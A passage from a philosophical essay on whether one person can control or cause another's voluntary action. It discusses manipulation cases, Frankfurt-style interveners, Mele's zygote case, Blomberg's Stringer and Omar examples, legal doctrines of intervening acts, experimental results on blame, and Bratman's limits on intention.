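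Buckareff also says it would make no difference if the neuroscientists only made the murder more likely, which seems too strong. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) repeats Alfred Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator gives him an urge to eat one. Carl can always resist the urge, but he gives in about 5 percent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for the snacks he eats depends on whether the urges arose naturally or came from subliminal messages. It would be odder still to deny that Carl ate them intentionally. Buckareff could say that Carl does his own weighing and Plum doesn't. But then the answer depends on how much of the deciding the manipulator takes over, and in a case like Carl's the two share control.

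Changing someone's values leaves the victim more to decide than changing the outcome of one deliberation does. In another of Mele's examples, Sally is one of the gentlest people alive until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and replaces them with a murderer's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, reflects on the desire, finds that it fits her values, makes a plan and carries it out that afternoon. She chooses the plan after the psychologists have finished their work, and could presumably change it if a policeman walked by.

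De Marco and Cyr compare Sally with Natalie, whose values change similarly because of a freak electromagnetic storm over her house. Many people will think that neither woman is responsible. One explanation is that the new values bypassed their capacities to control their mental lives, such as the ability to assess a value critically before adopting it. This "bypassing" view treats the two women alike. On a "manipulator-focused" view, Sally is excused because she was subjected to another agent's will, so Natalie has no excuse. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases involving natural forces favour the manipulator-focused view, but De Marco replies in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that they give no reason to adopt it.

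Natalie's case helps with the question of who has control, whichever view is right. If the storm reduced her control over what she does, nobody gained the control she lost.

### An intervener who never acts

Harry Frankfurt introduced a different kind of controller in 1969. In De Marco and Cyr's version, a neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain. She wants him to make a certain choice and can reliably predict whether he will. If she predicts that he won't, she will intervene to ensure that he does. Frank makes the choice for his own reasons, so she does nothing. It seems that he couldn't have chosen otherwise, but also that he is responsible, since he would have deliberated in exactly the same way if she had been absent.

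Frank is in the same position as Sally the learner driver, whose instructor never had to touch the dual controls, except that the neuroscientist can override Frank's choice, while the instructor could override only Sally's steering. Frank has guidance control but lacks regulative control. If guidance control is enough for voluntary action, as Fischer and Ravizza's account suggests, Frank acts voluntarily while someone else has assured control over which choice he makes. Frank is the source of his choice, and *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control* (Baril, 2020) describes the approach that grew out of Frankfurt's work as one on which the source of an action matters and unrealised possibilities don't.

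The neuroscientist has control without exercising it. To exercise it if Frank began to lean the other way, she would have to do to him what the other team did to Plum. On Buckareff's view, Frank would then not be choosing at all. So she can guarantee that Frank either makes the choice himself or has it forced into his head, but not that he makes it voluntarily.

### A creator with a thirty-year plan

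Mele's zygote case, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), requires no intervention after the agent is created. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows its laws and its exact state. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will develop into a man, Ernie, whose action thirty years later will bring the event about. Ernie grows up, thinks about what to do, and performs the action. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way.

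Diana doesn't bypass anything in Ernie, since he didn't exist when she acted. Ernie has whatever abilities Bernie has, so if Bernie acts voluntarily, it is hard to see how Ernie could fail to. Yet Diana's control is about as extensive as control could be. She succeeds, no one in the story can upset her plan, and with her knowledge she could presumably have chosen a zygote that would lead Ernie to do the action with his left hand on a particular day.

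In Dennett's terms, Diana is more like a gunner than a drone pilot. She needs no feedback because she makes no mistakes. De Marco and Cyr distinguish "online" manipulators, who monitor their victims and can correct them if they stray, from those who do all their work at the start. Frank's neuroscientist is an online manipulator, since she has to stay at her screen. De Marco and Cyr note that the people who implanted Sally's values, or the creator of a zygote, could die immediately afterwards and we would still think their victims lacked freedom.

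Whether Diana controls Ernie's action or merely causes it depends on what else she could have brought about. If she could have prevented the action only by making a different zygote, she would have got a different man, so her choice was about who would exist rather than what Ernie would do. But perhaps she could have changed the course of Ernie's life by creating the same zygote an hour later. A goddess with her knowledge could probably find some such change. If so, she and Ernie both control his action.

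### A dilemma about assured control

To have assured control over something B does, A needs a method that works whatever B would otherwise choose. If the method bypasses B's deciding, the result isn't B's voluntary action. If it works through B's deciding, B is still guiding what he does, so A shares control with him. Either way, A doesn't have sole control over a voluntary action.

| Case | Sole | Complete | Assured | Final | Is B's act voluntary? |
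|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat at gunpoint | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the thin sense |
| Device that moves limbs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone can switch it off | No |
| Device that implants a decision | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes, unless someone can switch it off | Disputed |
| Standby intervener | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if guidance control is enough |
| Creator of the zygote | No | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes, if determinism allows voluntary action |

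As the last row shows, the original argument excludes little. If Ernie acts voluntarily, A can have complete, assured and final control over B's voluntary action, and lack only sole control. Whether Ernie acts voluntarily depends on whether free action is possible in a deterministic world, as compatibilists think and incompatibilists deny.

Incompatibilists can say that neither Ernie nor Bernie is free. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people do act freely, because they can choose differently in exactly the same circumstances. Russell explains why this ability appears to protect them from controllers. God or a surgeon could implant a libertarian will in someone and still not control how that person used it. A goddess who created such a person couldn't work out from the laws of nature what he would do in thirty years. She could give him a bad temper and hope he acted as she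 wanted, but her control would be partial. For a libertarian, then, B isn't free if another agent's control over B is assured.

Compatibilists disagree about whether covert control removes freedom. Russell calls those who think it does "soft" compatibilists. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, hold that an agent is responsible only if his way of deciding is his own, and that it isn't his own if someone implanted it. Russell objects that, on this view, a difference in history alone makes a large moral difference. Two people could have identical abilities and make the same decisions for the same reasons, yet soft compatibilists would hold only one of them responsible.

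A "hard" compatibilist accepts that a person under covert control may be just as free as anybody else if his ability to reason is intact. On this view, Diana and Ernie share control. Russell defends a qualified version. He thinks the controller is in no position to blame the person he controls, because he decided whether that person would live up to his demands. Other people can still blame the person who is controlled. In Walden Two, the community in B. F. Skinner's novel whose planners condition its members, Russell thinks the members can hold one another responsible but the planners can't hold them responsible.

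David Hume faced the same question about God. According to Russell, Hume wavered over whether God, if he had set in motion the causes of human crimes, would be solely responsible for them or would share the responsibility with the criminals. The argument about sole control favours the second answer if the criminals acted voluntarily. But it doesn't follow that each party bears only part of the blame. Blomberg argues that someone can be fully, but not necessarily solely, blameworthy for another person's free action, and De Marco and Cyr note that a manipulator's responsibility needn't reduce the victim's.

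### How people judge manipulated agents

Much of this debate rests on what seems right to say about each case, so the judgments of people outside philosophy are relevant. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments with 480 participants each. Each participant read one version of one of six stories in which a first cause leads a second to bring about someone's death, then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement that each cause was morally responsible, acted of its own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into a single responsibility score.

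In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper wants to kill Cedric, who is having breakfast in the street below. The tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up and deliberately knocks a table into Cedric. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the coffee splashes the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded. The businessman kills Cedric intentionally in both versions.

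The first experiment compared these extremes, and the other six added one feature of manipulation at a time. The second person's responsibility did not change significantly when the first cause was a human being, when that human acted intentionally, or when he foresaw what the second person would do. Three other features lowered it. The table gives the mean scores for a second person who intended the death, each based on 120 participants.

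| What the experiment changed about the first cause | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| From an accident without a human agent to full manipulation | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| From foreseeing the second person's action to intending it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| From foreseeing the death to intending it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| From changing the second person's surroundings to bypassing his reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

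Only bypassing lowered the score below 4, the midpoint of the scale. This result is also stable, since the first and last experiments used the same full-manipulation stories and got scores of 3.52 and 3.63. The smaller effects are less certain, because the scores of 4.87 and 5.42 came from different groups of participants reading the same stories, and that gap of 0.55 is about as large as the effect of intending the death.

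Murray and Lombrozo also found that in three of the experiments, the first cause got a lower score if the second person was more of an agent, for example if he intended the death rather than merely foresaw it. This complicates the smaller effects, because the businessman can't have influenced the tourist, who had already dropped the pill. So people seem to hold someone somewhat less responsible when another person shares their purpose, whichever of them acted first. Bypassing, however, lowered the victim's score much more than anything about the victim lowered the manipulator's.

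They explain the results by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's intentions. Someone who intends a death will usually find another way if the first fails, so the death depends on his intention across many possible circumstances. This is close to Shepherd's idea of control as a success rate. They add that the more firmly an outcome depends on one person, the less firmly it tends to depend on the others. That may describe how people assign responsibility, but the obedient driver is a counterexample to it as a general claim about control.

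The averages also combine four questions that drew different answers. In the last experiment, participants tended to deny that the victim of bypassing acted of his own free will (2.78), but leaned towards agreeing that he caused the death (4.57). None of the questions was about who was in control. The drug also gave the businessman a desire, which he then carried out himself, so the results don't show what people would say about a device that implants a finished decision.

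Murray and Lombrozo argue that their findings count against Pereboom's kind of argument. People excuse a manipulated agent when someone has bypassed his reasoning, and determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. They also describe a study in which Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people judged each of them differently. Participants excused an agent less if a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than if a person had, which suggests that the presence of a manipulator also matters to them.

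When the manipulator worked by changing the surroundings, participants gave high scores to both the person who set up the killing (5.90) and the person who carried it out (5.42).

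## Can one person cause another's voluntary action?

Participants who gave high scores to both people were treating the killer's choice as one link in a chain of causes that someone else had started. Many lawyers and some philosophers think a free choice can't be such a link, because it starts a new chain. If they are right, it is hard to see how the dispatcher could control what the driver does. She can affect the van only through his choices. If nothing she says can cause him to choose the bridge, then when he takes it, she gets what she wants without having caused it.

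Dretske (1992), in *The Metaphysics Of Freedom*, compares ringing a bell with getting someone to wiggle his ears. If Dretske pushes a button and this makes a bell ring, he has rung the bell. If he offers Jimmy a dollar to wiggle his ears, Jimmy comes to believe that wiggling them will earn him a dollar, and he wiggles them because he wants the dollar. The offer caused the belief, and the belief helped to cause the wiggling. But nobody would say that Dretske wiggled Jimmy's ears, and it sounds wrong even to say that he made Jimmy wiggle them. Either a chain of causes that runs through someone's reasons is special in some way, or people differ from bells only in having more complicated mechanisms.

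### The intervening voluntary act

The best-known legal version of this idea comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that someone tracing the causes of a harm backwards stops on reaching a fully voluntary act. In one example, A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when B, who has nothing to do with A, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the forest fire and A did not, even though there would have been no flames without A's cigarette. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, their account treats coincidences the same way. If A knocks a man down and a falling tree happens to kill him as he lies there, A hasn't caused his death.

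Lawyers call this rule *novus actus interveniens* ("a new act intervening") or the autonomy doctrine. It covers only acts that are free and informed. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams's statement of it, which says that the second person replaces the first as the responsible one if he is old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure that the first person created. A poisoner who hands a nurse a syringe therefore still causes the patient's death if the nurse doesn't know what is in it.

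The doctrine makes it hard to explain why accomplices are guilty. Suppose a locksmith lends a burglar her tools, knowing what he wants them for. He breaks in freely, so under the doctrine she didn't cause the burglary. Sanford Kadish, an American legal scholar, argued in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that this is why the law needs separate rules for accomplices, which base the locksmith's guilt on the burglar's crime. Kadish later asked whether these rules could ever cover someone who helps a criminal recklessly. The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks the locksmith does causally influence what happens, by affecting the difference the burglar makes to the world.

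Joel Feinberg answered Hart and Honoré in *Causing Voluntary Actions* (1966). Dretske reports that Feinberg took their principle to limit what we can say a person did. If X talks Y into killing Z, the principle implies that Y killed Z and X did not, but X may still have caused Y to do it. Feinberg thought that the more expectable an act is, the less reason we have to say that it breaks the causal chain, even if it is voluntary.

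This seems right about the dispatcher. Only the person at the wheel drives over the bridge, but the driver takes it much more often when the dispatcher asks, which is good evidence that her asking is one of the causes. People also use verbs of action loosely in everyday speech. Blomberg points out that people say Stalin killed Trotsky, although Ramón Mercader used the ice axe.

### Stringer's two ways to have Mouzone killed

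Blomberg compares two cases, with characters loosely based on those in the television series *The Wire*. In *Lone Killer*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tracks Mouzone down and aims a handgun at him, knowing that if he pulls the trigger there is a 0.8 chance that Mouzone will die. He pulls it, and Mouzone dies immediately.

In *Testimony*, Stringer again wants Mouzone dead, and he knows that Mouzone murdered someone whom Omar, an armed robber, loved. Omar thinks the person died in an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer knows from Omar's character that if he tells Omar the truth, there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Stringer tells him the truth. Omar now wants revenge, but he could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone, finds him and shoots him dead.

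Blomberg argues that Stringer can be just as responsible for the killing in *Testimony* as in *Lone Killer*. He starts with basic actions, such as moving a finger. Someone is responsible for a basic action if he meets five conditions:

- He has direct control over it.
- He knows what he is doing.
- He knows whether it matters morally.
- He can feel and understand moral emotions such as guilt and indignation.
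- Nobody gave him the desires behind it by manipulation that bypassed his reasoning.

He is also blameworthy if the action is wrong and comes from ill will or a lack of concern for others.

A principle that Blomberg adapts from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio extends this responsibility to results. If a person is responsible for an action that causes an outcome, he is also responsible for the outcome and for bringing it about, provided he intended and foresaw that the action would cause it, or would be likely to, in roughly the way it did. Under the same conditions, if he is to blame for the action, he is also to blame for the outcome. The phrase "roughly the way it did" excludes flukes such as Davidson's stampeding pigs.

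In *Lone Killer*, Stringer is responsible for bending his finger, and Mouzone dies as Stringer intended and foresaw. In *Testimony*, Stringer is responsible for moving his lips, tongue and vocal cords, and Omar kills Mouzone as Stringer intended and foresaw. The principle doesn't specify how the action must lead to the outcome, so it still applies when the outcome depends on another person's free choice. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully blameworthy in both cases, meaning that he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully blameworthy too, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame for them to divide.

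Stringer and Omar needn't be equally to blame. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Omar alone is to blame for the brutality. Omar, unlike a handgun, can be made into a murderer, and Stringer may also have wronged him by doing so.

The argument assumes that people can be responsible for things that depend partly on luck. Some philosophers deny this. They think it would be strange if Stringer deserved less blame because a passing bird stopped the bullet. For them, he is responsible only for what he directly controls, so he isn't responsible for Mouzone's death in either case. Blomberg's argument is for people who already blame Stringer for the death when he fires the gun himself, and it doesn't try to refute those who don't.

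### Whether free actions have causes

Someone could object that Stringer can't have caused the killing because free actions don't have causes. Blomberg associates this view with the philosopher Carl Ginet, and thinks it makes ordinary life hard to understand. When a tourist asks a passer-by the way to the station and gets an answer, the question is surely one of the answer's causes.

Most libertarians can accept that an undetermined choice has causes of a weaker kind. Blomberg imagines that Stringer has poisoned Mouzone's food and that Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison is a cause of the death. Similarly, it may be up to Omar whether Stringer's news leads to a killing, but if he acts on the news, it is one of the killing's causes.

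A defender of Ginet could reply that the poison will kill Mouzone unless Omar stops it, whereas the news will do nothing unless Omar acts. The comparison shows that an outcome can depend on a free choice and still have earlier causes, but not that the choice itself has earlier causes.

An undetermined choice can also be predictable. Stringer knows Omar's fears, aims and values, so he can make a good guess about what Omar will do. Some libertarians think free will requires "torn" decisions, in which a person is so divided that nobody could predict either option with more than 50 percent confidence. Blomberg answers that Omar could have made these decisions in the past, and that they could have helped form the values that now make him predictable.

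Dretske accepts that a person's beliefs and desires can cause their intentional actions, but denies that whoever supplies the beliefs causes the action. On his theory, an action is a process in which a person's reasons produce a movement. Dretske causes Jimmy's belief about the dollar, and the belief helps to move Jimmy's ears, but Dretske doesn't cause the process by which the belief moves them. McCann (1993), in *Dretske on the metaphysics of freedom*, replies that whatever causes the first step of a causal sequence causes the sequence. If he is right, dividing an action into parts doesn't rule out outside causes.

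Little about control depends on how this argument is settled. Before Stringer speaks, Omar has no reason to kill Mouzone, so the chance that he will is close to zero. Afterwards it is 0.8. On Dahl's measure, Stringer's power over the killing is close to 0.8. Even someone who won't call this causing must accept that Stringer can raise the chance of a killing by speaking and keep it low by staying silent. If he can do that reliably, and for enough different outcomes, he has what a controller needs.

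### Second-class responsibility

Another objection is that Stringer isn't responsible for the killing in the same way in both cases. Davidson held that all our actions are, strictly speaking, things like bodily movements, and that the rest is up to nature. On this view, Stringer's killing of Mouzone in *Lone Killer* is the movement of his finger, described by its result. In *Testimony*, the killing is a movement of Omar's finger. So Stringer is responsible for an action when he fires the gun himself, but when Omar fires it, Stringer is responsible only for the outcome that Omar performed an action.

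Blomberg accepts that there is a difference here but thinks it has no moral importance. When people blame someone for an outcome and not for an action, they usually mean that he was careless. If Mouzone's bodyguard, Lamar, had fallen asleep at his post, someone might have told him that Mouzone's death was his fault without thinking he intended it. Stringer did intend Mouzone's death, regardless of who pulled the trigger.

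The philosopher Alfred Mele calls one kind of responsibility second-class. A drunk driver who kills pedestrians can't control his car at the time, so his responsibility for the killings comes from his earlier decision to drink. Mele told Blomberg that he didn't mean that the driver is less to blame for the killings than for the drinking, though that would be a natural inference. The same inference would suggest that Stringer is less to blame for what Omar does than if he had fired the gun, because his responsibility also comes from something he did earlier.

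Blomberg replies by changing the driver's motive. Suppose the driver got drunk because he wanted to drive wildly through the streets and kill people. His responsibility for the deaths still comes from his earlier drinking, but he is now fully to blame for them. So the driver in the original case was less to blame because he was reckless and didn't intend to kill anyone.

This is a good reply about blame, but it also shows how much blame can differ from control. Once he is drunk, the murderous driver is as helpless at the wheel as the reckless one. He can't choose whom he hits, or change his mind and drive home safely.

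### Sensitive and robust causes

Another of Dretske's explanations of why he doesn't wiggle Jimmy's ears is that the link between his offer and the wiggling is fragile, because Jimmy might not need a dollar that day, or might feel silly. This explanation uses an idea from David Lewis's postscripts to *Causation*. A cause is robust, or insensitive, if it would still have produced its effect in a wide range of slightly different circumstances, and sensitive if it would have done so only in a narrow range.

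Blomberg describes another case, *Authority*, that is useful for comparison. Stringer runs a criminal organisation and orders Roland, a junior member, to kill Mouzone, and Roland kills him. Suppose the link between what Stringer does and Mouzone's death holds or fails as follows.

| What is different | Stringer fires | Stringer tells Omar the truth | Stringer gives Roland the order |
|---|---|---|---|
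| Nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A bird flies in front of Stringer's gun | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| There is a police car outside Mouzone's house | Holds | Fails | Holds, a day late |
| A witness gives Mouzone an alibi for the old murder | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Omar and Roland have both sworn off violence | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The link through Omar holds in two of the five rows, and each of the other two links holds in four. Omar has many concerns besides revenge, and he responds to news. Roland also responds to news, but most of it makes no difference to whether he should carry out an order. He doesn't care who committed the old murder, and if he sees the police, he will come back tomorrow.

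The shot and the truth can still have the same chance of success. Suppose the shot could fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.1, while Omar might drop his plan for any of twenty unrelated reasons, each with a probability of 0.01. If no two of these happen together, each method fails 20 percent of the time. Dretske also separates sensitivity from improbability, using Lewis's example of someone who plants a bomb attached to a randomising device. If the bomb goes off and kills somebody, the person who planted it is the killer, however unlikely the explosion was.

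The table's result also depends on which rows it includes. If it had rows for a jammed gun, a gust of wind and a sudden sneeze, the shot would look fragile. Shepherd's success rates likewise depend on which cases are counted.

### Whether a sensitive cause excuses anyone

Marius Usher argues that people have robust control over the actions they are responsible for. On this view, a sensitive link through Omar might mean that Stringer isn't responsible for the shooting. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is responsible for a result only if he is its "causal source", which means roughly that his behaviour caused it more robustly than any other earlier event did. In *Testimony* the most robust cause of the shooting is normally Omar's own intention, since Omar can adjust to changes that Stringer never thought of. Stringer would therefore not be responsible.

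Blomberg replies that a link through a free agent can be robust, for example if Omar has such a fixed habit of avenging the people he loves that hardly anything would stop him. Blomberg also argues that people can be responsible for results they bring about by very sensitive routes. A murderer who kills with a Rube Goldberg machine is still responsible for the death, even if the machine could easily have failed. McCann similarly argues against Dretske that the results of a person's own actions are often sensitive too, but are still that person's doing.

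Blomberg thinks foresight is what matters for responsibility. Robustness seemed to matter because robust links are usually easier to foresee. But Diana, who created a zygote with a thirty-year plan in mind, knew exactly what would happen, so she didn't need a link that would also have held in other circumstances. Lewis was similarly inclined to say that a person who is better at predicting sensitive chains can kill in ways that other people can't.

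The "causal source" view has a further difficulty. Suppose a gang leader has ten gunmen and will send another if the first refuses. The leader's intention is a more robust cause of the victim's death than the intention of the gunman who fires, because the victim would have died even if that gunman had refused. If only the most robust cause is responsible, the gunman isn't responsible for the death. Deery and Nahmias might say he is still the source of his own shooting, but most people would blame him for the death as well.

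So sensitivity doesn't excuse Stringer. It bears much more directly on whether he has control. If the link fails whenever a police car is outside, and police cars are common, he will succeed less often. Blomberg agrees that robust causation and control are connected, though he thinks there are exceptions.

One exception is a controller who keeps changing her method. Suppose the dispatcher can tell from the driver's voice each morning what will persuade him. On Monday she mentions the toll, on Tuesday she asks nicely, and on Wednesday she says nothing because he is in a mood to do the opposite of what she asks. Monday's words would have failed on Tuesday, so each link is sensitive, but she gets the route she wants nearly every day. Only her ability to find something that works has to be robust, whereas a dispatcher with less insight needs words that will work on any morning.

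### Agreements and orders

Blomberg says that agreements and relationships of authority normally make the link through another person robust and foreseeable. In *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, Blomberg and Hindriks explain how an agreement does this by comparing two bank robberies. In both, one robber takes the bank's money while the other takes the customers' jewellery and phones. Each needs the other, because the customers would overpower a lone robber busy with the tellers, and the tellers would alert the police if a lone robber were busy with the customers.

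In the shared robbery, the two robbers have planned everything together. In the parallel robberies, they have never spoken, but each has overheard the other's plan and noticed him watching the bank, and each goes in expecting the other to follow.

Suppose one of the tellers has a panic attack and takes a long time to fetch the money. In the parallel robberies, the man with the jewellery finishes first and leaves, since he only wanted the other robber to keep the tellers too busy to call the police. The customers then attack the other robber. In the shared robbery, the man with the jewellery stays, because he intends both thefts to succeed and is disposed to help if something goes wrong. The agreement makes the outcome robust by giving each robber a reason to deal with problems in the other's part of the job.

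An order can do something similar. The dispatcher's honest report about the tunnel loses its effect when the driver sees that the lorry has gone. But if the driver takes the bridge because the firm told him to, he can change his mind about the tunnel and still be on the bridge at noon. The dispatcher can also check where he is and repeat the order, and the driver knows he will have to explain himself if he ignores it. The link then breaks only if something makes him less willing to obey, such as a quarrel with the firm or a better job offer.

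That is also a weakness. Omar will abandon his plan if he learns that Mouzone is innocent, and an honest driver will do the same if he sees that the dispatcher was mistaken. Someone who has stopped checking the reasons for himself carries out mistaken orders as reliably as good ones.

Robustness doesn't by itself make anyone more blameworthy. Blomberg and Hindriks compare a skilled sniper with a clumsy marksman, each of whom shoots an innocent person dead. The marksman can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't think he would succeed, unless he means that he didn't really want to hit anyone. They also cite experiments in which people's judgments of blame didn't vary with a shooter's skill. They do think that the partners in the shared robbery are normally more blameworthy than the parallel robbers, but the reason is that each partner also intends the other's criminal plan to succeed. The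 sniper has more control than the marksman over whether the victim dies, so two people can deserve the same blame with very different amounts of control.

### How far responsibility shows control

The law doesn't follow Blomberg's symmetry. In *Deception*, another of his cases, Omar's beloved really did fall from the balcony, and Stringer uses fabricated evidence to convince Omar that Mouzone murdered her. According to Blomberg, an American court could convict Stringer of instigating murder. German law has a doctrine of "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator", which could make both men guilty as perpetrators of the same murder. The doctrine would also apply if D knew that A wanted to kill a certain man, pointed at someone else and told A that this was the man. But Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable in *Testimony*.

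He thinks this may be sensible policy. A court has to work out afterwards what Stringer knew and wanted, and lies, threats and orders are evidence of ill will and foresight in a way that a true statement isn't. But he sees no moral difference that would make Stringer responsible for the killing in *Deception* but not in *Testimony*. In both cases, Stringer has the same aim and can foresee the result equally well.

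Stringer has a much wider range of control, however, when he lies in *Deception* than when he tells the truth in *Testimony*. Blomberg at one point supposes that only Stringer and Mouzone know about the murder in *Testimony*. If so, Stringer has a good deal of control over whether Omar kills Mouzone. He can bring about a killing with a probability of 0.8 by speaking, and he can almost certainly prevent one by keeping quiet. But he can't direct Omar at anyone else, because the truth implicates only Mouzone. In *Deception* he can choose the victim, provided he can make the evidence convincing. If Blomberg is right, Stringer is still fully responsible for the killing in both cases.

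People can also be responsible for an act they had no control over. Kutz (2007) points out that many crimes would have happened with or without the accomplice's help. If the burglar could have borrowed the same tools from someone else, the locksmith made no difference to whether he broke in, but she is still an accomplice. Blomberg's principle doesn't directly cover her unless her help was a cause of the burglary. But the principle gives only sufficient conditions for responsibility, so it leaves open whether there are other ways to be responsible.

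Control doesn't guarantee responsibility either. A small child may discover that screaming in a shop gets her father to buy sweets, that sulking gets him to take her home and that holding his hand gets him to carry her. She can bring him into several states whenever she likes, but she is too young to blame for what he does.

Blomberg's argument supports a narrower claim than that Stringer controlled Omar. If Stringer is responsible for Omar's act in the way Blomberg describes, then something Stringer did was a cause of it, and events went roughly as Stringer intended and foresaw. That rules out the idea that a free choice always blocks another person's influence. But the argument concerns one act with one result, and control requires that a different aim would have led to a different result. Stringer comes closer to control with Roland, whom he could have ordered to shoot somebody else or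 go home.

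## Deciding and directing what another person does

People often talk about deciding what someone else will do. Parents decide that a child will have a bath, and managers decide that the night shift will start an hour earlier. Similarly, when Stringer orders Roland to kill Mouzone, he seems to have decided what Roland will do. But Roland could refuse, and if it is up to him whether to obey, it is unclear what Stringer has decided.

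Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, describes a gentler case. A colleague telephones him and asks him to find a document in the office they share. He doesn't know where it is, so she tells him to check the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her own desk, where he finds it. She asks him to scan it and email it to her, which he does after hanging up. If we call the colleague Maya and the searcher Tom, then Tom does all the walking and opening of drawers, but Maya seems to decide where he looks. Whether she can decide this depends partly on what a person can intend.

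### Three limits on what a person can intend

An intention is a stronger commitment than a desire. Tom can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at work, but he can't sensibly intend both. Once he intends to go to the beach, he stops weighing it up, looks for a way to get there and turns down plans that conflict with it. The American philosopher Michael Bratman, who gave the best-known account of intention along these lines, distinguished three limits that philosophers have put on what anyone can intend:

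- The own-action condition: people can intend only their own actions.
- The control condition: people can intend only what they believe they can control.
- The settle condition: people can intend only what they believe their intention settles.

Under the own-action condition, Maya can intend to say something that will get Tom to look in the desk, but she can't intend that he look there. The control condition lets her intend that he look if she believes he will do as she says. The settle condition requires her to believe that her intention settles whether he looks, which makes it hard to see how people can act together at all.

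### If one person settles it, what is left for the other?

Suppose Maya and Tom are going to have dinner together. It seems that each must intend that they have dinner together, since they won't just happen to eat at the same table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a problem with this that the philosopher David Velleman raised. If Maya's intention settles that they will have dinner together, it also settles that Tom will come. But then it isn't up to Tom whether he comes, and they are hardly doing this together.

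One possible solution is that each person intends only his or her own part. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, thinks this leaves too little commitment. If someone's part in a walk is to walk at a certain pace, he could intend to do his part and also intend to trip his companion. If "his part" instead means his part in a walk they take together, he can't intend it unless he already takes the other person's part as settled.

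Velleman's own solution is that each has a conditional intention. Maya intends that they have dinner if Tom intends the same, and Tom intends it if Maya does. Roth (2004) objects in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* that if Maya's intention depends on Tom's and Tom's depends on hers, then hers depends on itself. She intends to have dinner with Tom if she intends to, which doesn't commit her to anything. Two enemies could each intend to shoot if the other does, but it wouldn't follow that either should now decide to shoot.

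Bratman replied to Velleman by appealing to prediction. Someone can intend to get a tan this afternoon without controlling the sun, as long as he can reasonably expect it to shine. In the same way, Maya can intend that she and Tom have dinner if she can predict that he will intend it too. Predicting what Tom will freely decide doesn't settle the decision for him.

The first of Roth's two objections to a simple version of this reply is that people who act together don't treat each other's actions as something merely to predict, like the weather. He imagines someone who wants a friend to join a political demonstration but knows that the friend would never get round to it. This person suggests lunch in town and a film two hours later, predicting that they will come across the march in between and that the friend will join in. The prediction justifies the person in intending that they join the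 march, but this doesn't look like an intention to do something together. Roth doesn't rely heavily on this example, since not everyone thinks that partners owe each other more respect than this.

His main objection is that prediction disrupts Maya's own reasoning. She can rely on Tom's intention only if it is sound, and it is sound only if she is going to come. So she has to predict that she will intend to come before she can form that intention. But if she has already concluded that she will intend to come, there is nothing left for her to decide.

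Roth discusses an arms smuggler who is about to take an ethics course. Someone tells him that the course is very effective and that he will decide to give up smuggling. The smuggler believes it, takes the course, and decides to give up smuggling for the reasons he learns there. Roth says that this is possible only if he forgets the prediction or doesn't attend to it while he is deciding. That seems too strong, because the prediction was that the arguments would persuade him. If he skipped the arguments because he already knew the result, nothing would persuade him and the prediction would be false. So he can know what he will decide and still have to make the decision.

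Bratman's own version avoids the objection, as Roth accepts. Maya only has to believe that Tom will intend to have dinner *if* she intends to. The matter stays open until she forms her intention, which then settles it. Tom can have the same belief about her. Roth still objects that Maya can't see Tom's intention as settling the matter in the way hers does, because she would then have to take her own intention for granted.

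The safe with two keys suggests why this needn't worry her. Ann and Bob can each settle whether it opens, as long as the other is certain to turn a key. Similarly, Maya and Tom can each settle whether they have dinner, as long as the other is willing. Velleman's problem arises only if one person's settling something prevents the other from settling it too.

### Whether the limits are right

The own-action condition's many defenders say that "Maya intends that Tom check the desk" is short for something like "Maya intends to do what it takes to get Tom to check the desk". Ferrero (2013) rejects this in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* He starts with a simpler attitude he calls aiming, which is having a goal and steering towards it. The agent has to do the steering herself, from wherever she is, but the starting point is different from the goal, just as an archer has to draw her own bow but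 aims at the target.

Ferrero argues that a goal can be far removed from anything the agent does, and can include other people's actions. An agent can sometimes achieve such a goal by watching events go well and being ready to step in if they don't. He thinks intentions are more complicated than aims, but still not limited to the agent's own actions.

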